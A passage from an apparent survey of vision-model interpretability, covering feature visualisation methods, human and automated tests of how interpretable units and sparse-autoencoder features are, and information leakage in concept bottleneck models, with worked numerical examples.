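| It only rises or only falls as the inputs increase | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No |
| Its rate of change has a known limit | Only whether the activation is nearer the maximum or minimum, and only if the limit is low |
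| It is linear in two or more inputs | Not in general |
| It is linear in one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

The theorem assumes that pixel values and activations have fixed limits and that the visualisation finds the true extremes, so better optimisation cannot avoid its conclusion. A similar argument applies to the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, because two units can have the same top ten photographs and respond differently to all others.

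The theorem shows that the prediction is not guaranteed to work, because for nearly every function there is another with the same extremes for which it fails. It does not show how often training produces such functions, which remains an open question. The theorem is therefore compatible with experiments in which people used visualisations to predict units' responses better than chance.

If simple functions are easier to infer from their extremes, people should find more linear units easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with human scores for 84 units of Inception v1. People scored higher on units whose gradient changed direction less over the first steps of optimisation, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle of change and the score. The evidence is weak, because a measure based on the whole optimisation path showed no relationship with the scores.

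They conclude that feature visualisation can help explore hypotheses but not confirm them, and recommend always combining it with other methods, such as looking at real images. They also propose building more structure into networks, such as units that behave more linearly, because guaranteeing that a visualisation is reliable requires knowing something in advance about the function being visualised.

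### Matching real images instead of maximising activation

Newer methods are designed to keep the picture close to real images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts with about 50 reference images. For a class unit these are photographs of the class, and for an inner unit they are the image patches that activate it most. VITAL then adjusts a noise image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references.

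VITAL sorts each channel's activations by size and compares them with the sorted average for the reference images. Suppose a channel responds to eyes and has four positions. If the sorted reference values are 0, 1, 2 and 9, and the synthetic image gives 1, 7, 8 and 9, the squared differences are 1, 36, 36 and 0, with a mean of 18.25. Filling the image with eyes therefore increases the error, whereas activation maximisation may reward it. For inner units, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit, which reduces the influence of background such as the grass behind an animal.

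The pictures are much easier to recognise. The table gives the share of class visualisations that CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified correctly.

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| MACO | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| VITAL | 67% | 64% | 68% |
| Photographs | 69% | 66% | 65% |

Zhu and Cangelosi found that visualisations of a vision transformer were more diffuse than those of convolutional networks, and attributed this to the transformer's global attention. VITAL produced clear visualisations of similar transformers, which suggests that their visualisation method was at least partly responsible.

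Görgün and colleagues also ran a study in which 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name, rated how well pictures of inner units matched reference images, and described unlabelled pictures in their own words. VITAL received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 as the other methods. The descriptions of its pictures were also closer to the correct class, by more than 0.2 on a text-similarity scale.

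These tasks mainly measure whether people can recognise what a picture shows. The comparison with reference images also favours VITAL, because it uses such images to make its pictures. In a smaller study, 42 people predicted how changes to an image, such as covering part of it, would affect a unit's activation, which is closer to a test of whether visualisations show what the unit responds to. For nine inner units, people were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the standard method. VITAL's advantage was therefore much smaller than in the earlier tasks.

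The reference images strongly affect the result. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the references for ResNet-50, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 67% to 47%, although ResNet-50 still classified almost all of them correctly. Clarity and faithfulness can also conflict. For the mushroom class "agaric", weighting activations by their contribution left mainly the cap and its colouring, which may be what the network uses, while the unweighted picture showed a more recognisable whole mushroom.

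### Using image generators

Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to represent the distribution of natural images, p(x). They then sample images from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where s(x) is a feature's activation and β sets its influence. Suppose 1% of natural images contain a heart shape and give a feature an activation of 5, while the rest give 0. With β = 1, each heart image becomes e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely relative to the others, so hearts make up about 60% of the samples. The samples show a range of images instead of a single extreme.

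The researchers tested the method on 100 features from the image model DINOv3, which they extracted with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO, and feature activations were similar for both. Görgün and colleagues had raised the general concern that when a method uses a generator, nobody can tell which parts of a picture come from the generator and which from the network under study.

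Researchers have also begun to visualise features inside image generators. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimises the compressed representation from which a diffusion model produces an image. The optimisation starts from an image the model generated with the feature already turned up, so some of the final picture may come from that starting image.

### What clearer pictures cannot settle

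More natural pictures address the complaint that visualisations are hard to recognise. VITAL also addresses the mismatch in earlier layers, because it matches the activations there to those that real images produce. But a good score on the similarity test would be weaker evidence for VITAL's visualisations, since the method optimises something close to what the test measures. Even with realistic pictures, a few examples of strong activation don't establish how a unit responds to other images.

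Making a visualisation look realistic can even hide what a researcher needs to see. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that images may need to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature, which is one that a network relies on only because of a coincidence in its training data. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may miss unnatural patterns that the model relies on.

A visualisation is therefore most useful when it suggests something to test, as a V shape in a picture of Cammarata's cat-and-car unit would.

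Görgün and colleagues suggest using VITAL to study how pruning affects a network's features. For class units, though, the original and pruned networks would use the same reference photographs, so their pictures could look alike even if the features had changed. With activation maximisation, the pictures could differ even if the unit responded to photographs much as before, because pruning could alter the path from noise to picture. Measuring both networks' activations on the same new photographs would avoid both problems.

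## Experiments on whether people can understand the features

A picture or label for a unit is useful only if it helps people predict how the unit responds to new inputs. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether pictures and labels do help, using methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people respond to controlled stimuli. Most of these experiments used image networks.

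### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a task that later studies adopted. For each unit of Inception v1, the participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. Between the two sets are two new photographs, one strongly activating and one very weakly activating, and the participant has to pick the strongly activating one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

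People were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% of the time when they were feature visualisations made with the standard method. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Only ten people took part, but photographs also worked better in a second experiment with 23 people, in which experts and lay participants did not differ significantly. Units that other researchers had selected as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones. The number of examples made more difference. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for visualisations.

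Photographs may have an advantage because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations mainly serve to predict how units behave on natural images. A more serious limitation is that the two test photographs come from opposite extremes, which makes the task as easy as possible. The researchers were also often surprised by participants' correct answers and did not know how participants had reached them.

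### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters of feature visualisation argue that it isolates what causes a unit to respond. Photographs that activate a dog-face unit also contain eyes, fur and grass, so they leave the cause unclear. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim with 323 people recruited online. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

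People were right 68% of the time when given feature visualisations as examples. They scored 66–67% with photographs, with a mixture of the two, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. With no examples, they scored 60%. The simple rule of always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast.

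Two of the researchers took the test and scored 69% with visualisations and 73% with photographs, so careless participants do not explain the low scores. But accuracy varied widely between units. In the similar test by Görgün and colleagues, people scored 87% with the same method, so the absolute scores depend heavily on the choice of units and image changes.

### Larger networks and more training data

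If superposition makes units hard to understand, larger networks might have units that are easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this with the forced-choice task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They compared nine image networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some networks shared an architecture but had learned from different amounts of data, about 1 million or 400 million images. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of the responses passed quality checks.

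People scored around 80% for every network when the examples were photographs, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. None of the networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. People scored lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Training on more data did not make the networks easier to understand.

One of the nine networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which should also make its visualisations clearer. People scored significantly higher with visualisations of this network than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50. Among the networks with visualisations, only GoogLeNet came close. Photographs were far more helpful than visualisations, even for the robust network.

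The scores of about 80% also depended on using extreme test photographs. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers replaced the most strongly activating test photographs with ones at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. They made the weakly activating photographs less extreme in the same way. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were visualisations. With photographs as examples, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the original task were not necessarily easy in these harder versions.

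A unit might do one thing at its most extreme activations and another at more moderate ones, which would make the harder test unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for this in 15 units and found that each unit's activations formed a single smooth peak. This is only weak evidence against the possibility, because a polysemantic unit could also produce one smooth peak. But if units behave differently at moderate activations, extreme examples are a poor guide to the units' behaviour anyway.

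### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Longer tasks are even less practical. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took an average of 25 minutes to name two SAE features and predict their activations.

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to match people's judgements of which images look alike. For each test photograph q, the program calculates

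Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong examples − average similarity to the weak examples

It then estimates the probability of choosing correctly as

p = σ(α(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

Here q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly, q⁻ is the other one, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant α sets how quickly the probability changes. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.7 to the strong examples and 0.4 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 and −0.2, which are 0.5 apart, so if α is 6, then p = σ(6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test photographs.

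The researchers set α using 5% of the units with human scores. The program's averages for the networks and conditions in the 2023 study correlated at 0.98 with the human averages. For individual units, the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum that the noise in the human scores allows. They then used the program to score units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had tested, and selected the highest and lowest. As predicted, 236 new participants found the high-scoring units easier than random ones and the low-scoring units harder.

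The researchers used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). Much of the variation between networks came from the number of units with very low scores. The researchers also followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its average jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learned simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaced them with more complex ones.

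The score measures whether a unit's images look alike, which isn't quite the same as whether people understand the unit. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because its units respond to colour. A unit that responds to an abstract property shared by very different pictures could score poorly.

*C²R* (2026) made a similar check on the automatic scores for SAE features in language models. Three people predicted the activations of 30 Gemma-2-2B features from their descriptions, as the scoring model GPT-5-mini does. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is more informative, because two judges can often agree by giving the most common answer.

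### Solving the task by elimination

Colin and colleagues showed that people can solve the forced-choice task without knowing what activates the unit. For example, if all the weakly activating examples show corn and so does one of the test photographs, the other photograph is probably the right answer, whatever the unit responds to.

To measure the effect, they repeated the task for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 with uninformative examples. Participants saw images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, instead of the most strongly activating images. Participants who relied on these images alone should have scored 50%, but 62 participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 46 participants scored 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

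Subtracting these baselines reverses an earlier ranking. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 was 27 points above (the original scores are rounded). The reversal shows that differences of a few points in this task are not trustworthy. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had themselves considered only differences of at least 10 points practically relevant. The reversal doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand, because people may rely less on elimination when the other examples are informative. The Machine Interpretability Score may have the same weakness as the task, since its formula includes similarity to the weak examples and its designers checked it against human scores from this task.

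Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) found in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that testing single units can also hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's units are less interpretable than its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. However, when Zimmermann and colleagues applied their automatic score to SAE features in an exploratory test, they found no systematic improvement over the original units.

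### Where a feature is and what it represents

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues used SAE features from the final layers of six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs (supervised training). The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, were foundation models, which are trained on broad data to serve many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

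To compare features with similar roles, the researchers chose 559 photographs of different kinds of things. For each photograph and network, they took the three features that contributed most to the classification, which gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network. For each feature, participants saw a visualisation, the nine photographs that activated it most, and heat maps of where it was active.

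In the "where" task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Let p be the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower heat-map value than the one they clicked, and m the share of pixels below the average value. The score, called localizability, is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

For a small feature, 80% of the pixels might be below average, so m = 0.8. A click with p = 0.9 then scores 0.75, and one with p = 0.4 scores 0.25. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but clicks at random positions in this photograph would average only 0.35, because most of them would land on pixels below the average. The score therefore somewhat underrates guesses about small features.

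In the "what" task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A description's plausibility is its similarity to the active regions of the nine photographs, measured with a version of CLIP. Mismatched descriptions and images score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Free descriptions avoid the hints that a list of answers gives. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), by contrast, 32 participants chose from two automatic labels, a random label and "None of the above".

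Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their checks. The table gives localizability as a percentage.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Supervised | Supervised | Images alone | Images alone | Images and text | Images and text |
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
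| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Measured from the chance level of 0.19, SigLIP's plausibility score is about a quarter lower than ViT-B's, although the raw differences in plausibility are small. ViT-B also kept its lead when the researchers replaced CLIP with six other models to judge the descriptions.

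The localizability results are less certain for some networks. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different kind of heat map, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind.

The results also depend on the SAEs. When the researchers trained new SAEs from different random seeds, only 50–84% of the original features had a reasonably close match. Restricting the analysis to these features changed localizability by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised networks still scored higher. But the SAE for ViT-B reproduced only 72% of the variation in the network's activations, compared with 90% for SigLIP, so the comparison leaves out more of the supervised network than of SigLIP.

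### Focused features and human categories

The best predictor of the scores was locality, meaning how far a feature's activity concentrates in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer index:

H = (√n − S/R)/(√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels in the heat map, S is the sum of their values, and R is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the values (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) give 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1. Across the six networks, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

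A likely reason is that a feature active on one part of an object gives people something specific to look at, whereas they have to guess what the active regions have in common when a feature covers half the image. DINOv3's training objective encourages local features, and the model scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of locality.

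Locality may distinguish networks better than it distinguishes units within a network. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues measured the local contrast in each unit's activation maps and found that it had almost no relationship with how well people understood the unit. But they used a different measure and task, so the two results do not directly conflict.

The other good predictor was whether a network groups things into the same broad categories as people do. For example, people consider a buffalo and a spider more alike than either is to grass. Agreement with such judgements in the THINGS dataset correlated at about 0.85 with all three measures. In a second dataset, the correlations were weaker and not significant. Agreement with people on fine distinctions, such as which of two butterflies looks more like a third, did not predict the scores, and neither did relying on the same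 parts of an image as people do.

Colin and colleagues also report that interpretability is unrelated to how well the networks perform, though their data can't rule out a moderate trade-off. The correlations with classification accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, about as strong as the one across 835 networks, but with only six networks they were not significant. The small sample also makes it hard to separate locality from agreement with human categories, since networks that have one may tend to have the other. The experiment covered only final layers and mostly one network size.

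### Confidence and accuracy

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence was only weakly related to the quality of the descriptions. If a feature's examples all show birds, for instance, a participant may confidently answer "bird" even if the feature responds to the branches behind them.

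In the 2023 forced-choice task, confident answers were correct more often than less confident ones for almost all networks when the examples were photographs, but for at most two networks when they were feature visualisations.

These findings are a reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether a feature makes sense. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at the images for each feature and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable. A network like DINOv2 could score well on this question even if people were wrong about what its features represent.

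### Evidence about size

ViT-S and ViT-B are the only two networks in the 2026 experiment that differ mainly in size. ViT-B's final layer has 768 dimensions, twice as many as ViT-S's. ViT-B's localizability was 5.7 points higher, and people agreed more about its features, but their descriptions were equally plausible for both networks. This is only weak evidence that the larger network is easier to understand, because it comes from one pair and the SAE for ViT-S also had half as many features.

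Zimmermann and colleagues found that units in wider layers tended to get higher automatic scores, as the superposition account predicts. For convolutional and fully connected layers, the correlation was 0.94, but they calculated it from the averages of five groups of layers, which hides most of the variation between individual layers. Wider layers are also often deeper, and deeper layers tended to score higher too. In the forced-choice experiments with people, a 13-fold increase in parameters brought no improvement, although those networks differed in architecture as well as size.

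None of these experiments tests compression, because each network learned its features separately. A pruned network starts with the larger network's features and may keep them at a size where a network trained from scratch would learn different ones.

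## Training networks with labelled concepts

The networks in these experiments could learn whatever features helped with their task. Researchers can also choose the concepts beforehand, label examples of them, and train a network to represent them in known places. The main difficulty is that training only rewards agreement with the labels, and an activation can match the labels while also carrying other information.

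### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary image classifiers into models with two stages. The first stage, g, computes one score per concept from the image x. The second, f, computes the answer from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Suppose a model has to distinguish American goldfinches from yellow warblers using two concepts. For one photograph, the first stage gives "yellow breast" a score of 0.9 and "black wings" a score of 0.3. The second stage computes

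goldfinch = 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.7

warbler = 4 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.3 = 3.3

and the model answers "warbler". A birdwatcher who can see that the wings are black changes the second concept score to 1. The totals become 4.8 and 2.6, and the answer changes to "goldfinch". Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention. Probes and TCAV offer no equivalent, because they don't give the network a single number per concept that a user could correct.

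Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where y is the correct answer, cⱼ is the label for concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. Suppose a change to the weights lowers the task loss by 0.05 but raises the total concept loss by 2. With λ = 0.01, L falls by 0.03, so training favours the change. With λ = 0.1, L rises by 0.15. Sequential training avoids this trade-off by fitting the first stage to the concept labels alone and then fitting the second stage to its scores. Independent training fits the second stage to the true concept labels instead.

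Koh and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, for which they used 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The second contains about 36,000 knee X-rays, from which the model predicts the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs.

| | Birds: wrong species | X-rays: root-mean-square error |
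|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on X-rays. Its concept scores were wrong about 3% of the time on birds, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network. When the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that matched the species in training but not in testing, the joint model misclassified 48% of the birds and the ordinary network 63%.

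Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from doctors using the system. The benefit also depended on how the model was trained. A joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01 became slightly less accurate when given the true concepts, which suggests that its second stage had learned to use other information in the concept scores.

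The original CUB dataset has 312 attributes per photograph, so labelling it took about 3.7 million judgements, each made by a single online worker. To reduce errors, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave all its photographs the same labels. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, even in photographs that hid the wings.

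### Aligning axes with concepts

A strict bottleneck discards everything that is not on the list. Concept whitening gives only some of a layer's axes a concept and leaves the others free. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced a normalisation step inside an image classifier with

z′ = QᵀW(z − μ)

Here z is the layer's activation vector and μ is its average. The matrix W whitens the activations, which means it rescales and mixes them so that every axis has a variance of 1 and no two axes are correlated. Any rotation Q preserves both properties, which is the same freedom that prevents unlabelled data from determining the concepts. Chen and colleagues used labelled pictures to choose the rotation.

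For example, suppose that after whitening, airplane pictures average (0.6, 0.8) and bed pictures average (−0.8, 0.6). Rotating the axes to point in these two directions turns the averages into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first axis now stands for airplanes and the second for beds. The match is less exact with real pictures, and training searches for the rotation that gives each concept's examples the highest average activation on their own axis. Training alternates between this search and the main task.

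Chen and colleagues applied concept whitening to four networks already trained to classify scenes. After one more pass through the data, each network's accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the original. They also divided the similarity of activations for pictures of different concepts by the similarity for pictures of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 after concept whitening, so the concepts were much better separated.

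An axis trained on a concept may detect something simpler. In the second layer of one network, the pictures that most activated the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. An early layer can't recognise airplanes, so training aligned the axis with the closest feature the layer could detect.

Sparse Concept Anchoring needs far fewer labels. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small autoencoders to reproduce colours, each given as three numbers for red, green and blue. They scaled every activation vector z to length 1, and for a few examples labelled "red" they added the penalty

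1 − z · v

where v is a direction chosen before training. The penalty is 0 when z points along v and 1 when the two are at right angles. Another penalty spread the activations of different colours apart. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064, or 0.09%, were enough to organise the layer around red in all 60 training runs.

A concept is easy to remove when its position is known. Suppressing the red direction while the network ran raised the error on pure red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network produced medium grey. It did not affect lime, cyan or purple. Permanently deleting the weights of the red dimension also destroyed cyan, which shared that dimension. After the researchers added penalties that pushed other colours out of the dimension, deletion affected red but none of the six other colours listed.

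These figures come from the most selective of the trained models. The networks also had four or five dimensions for inputs of only three numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether anchoring works when a network has many more features than dimensions and cannot easily reserve a dimension for a single concept.

### How a concept score leaks

Leakage occurs when a concept score contains information that the concept's label does not. Suppose a bottleneck model has to distinguish species A from species B in photographs that never show the beak, and 60% of the birds in each species have curved beaks. The best estimate for "curved beak" is then 0.60 for every photograph. But the first stage might use the plumage to output 0.60 for species A and 0.62 for species B. The second stage can compute

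1,000 × (score − 0.61)

which is −10 for A and 10 for B, and identify the species almost perfectly. A user would see nearly the same beak score for both.

Joint training encourages this leakage because moving the score from 0.60 to 0.62 raises the average concept loss on species B by only 0.0008 nats, while the task loss falls from 0.69 nats to almost zero. Leakage also makes corrections misleading. If someone learns that a bird's beak is curved and sets the score to 1, the second stage computes 390 and predicts "B" with near certainty, although curved beaks are equally common in A.

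Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the definition of this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Ĉ is the score, C is the true label and Y is the answer. If A and B are equally common, the true beak label contains 0 bits of information about the species and the leaky score contains 1 bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

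### Evidence of leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained joint models on the knee X-rays with only one concept in the bottleneck. Their errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, while predictions from the true value of the same concept had errors from 0.59 to 0.80. The models' concept scores must therefore have contained information beyond the concept itself. Sequential and independent models had errors much closer to those from the true concept, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only reliable option.

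However, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the first stage had not been trained on the task. They trained it to recognise two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second model then used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. The true labels could not help with this, since every digit was "not 4" and "not 5", but the second model was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

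The scores varied because some digits look more like a 4 than others. A 9, for example, usually looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, and this difference helps tell odd digits from even ones. Mahinpei and colleagues also used meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries through the space of possible images. These leaked too, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

Missing concepts made the problem worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were present. The researchers labelled only two of the properties and trained both stages jointly. They measured performance by the probability that the model ranks a random "yes" above a random "no", where 0.5 is guessing. The two true labels alone would give 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999, so its concept scores must have contained information about the third property. Adding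 an unlabelled unit for that property didn't solve the problem, because the unit did not consistently learn the property.

Concept whitening does not prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened model on digits, with "is 1" and "is 2" assigned to separate axes, and could still predict each concept from the other's axis. Whitening removes correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other. If x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x². The feature maps behind each axis also contain more information than the single averaged value used to check the concepts.

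Irrelevant concepts can also be used to test for leakage in models whose concept list is mostly sensible. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, and starts with the least relevant. It then compares how well the predicted scores and the true labels of those concepts predict the answer. If the predicted scores do much better, this indicates leakage, even if the scores are accurate.

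### Whether the score depends on the right part of the image

A network can also score a concept accurately for the wrong reason, for example by inferring "striped wings" from the shape of the head. Margeloiu and colleagues checked for this with attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. The researchers acknowledged that existing map methods might be unsuitable for concept bottlenecks.

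Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested this more directly by blurring the relevant body part. They used a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector and shows the user a score calculated from that vector as an explanation. Blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area lowered the score by half as much.

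The species-wide labels are partly responsible, because they agree with the original labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that reaches 95% agreement with them must therefore predict some attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. A model that first recognised the species and then output its typical attributes would get a perfect concept score.

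Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on the true concept labels for individual photographs. The best identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while papers on concept models commonly report more than 70%. The labelled concepts alone evidently can't account for that accuracy. Still, 37.5% isn't an upper limit, since the labels contain mistakes and a yes-or-no label leaves out visual detail.

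To find out where the rest comes from, they trained models in which each concept score could depend on only a small patch of the image. A linear classifier then predicted the species from the scores.

| What each concept score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
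| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the information about the species therefore came from outside the small patches, though very small patches also made the concepts harder to recognise. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Even with small patches, concept scores often peaked in the wrong place. With species-wide labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The head identifies the species well, so the model could use it to predict every attribute the species shares. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

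### Attempts to prevent leakage

Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.60 and 0.62. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the answer, so accuracy should have been about 50%. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores but fell to about 50% with rounded ones.

However, rounding barely helped on the bird photographs with species-wide labels. Saralajew and colleagues could predict the species from a joint model's scores with 69.0% accuracy before rounding and 68.5% after. The model has 112 yes-or-no values after rounding, and eight are enough to give each of the 200 species a different code. With labels for individual photographs, rounding reduced accuracy from 57% to 52%.

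Other methods penalise extra information during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such penalties lowered leakage for every type of concept model and all three image datasets it tested. But a model can also have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer, in which case they don't explain it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information about the answer the concept scores in four designs contained than the true concepts did. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and a design called ProbCBM 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image instead of its concepts.

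Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because it can make up for concepts missing from the list, such as "scales" for identifying reptiles. To keep this extra information from interfering with corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to remain accurate when a user replaces all the predicted concepts with true ones. This addresses the practical problem that arises when a score of 1 means "species B" instead of "curved beak". The concepts still don't fully explain the answer, but Espinosa Zarlenga points out that no incomplete list could, with or without leakage.

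### Concepts supplied by other models

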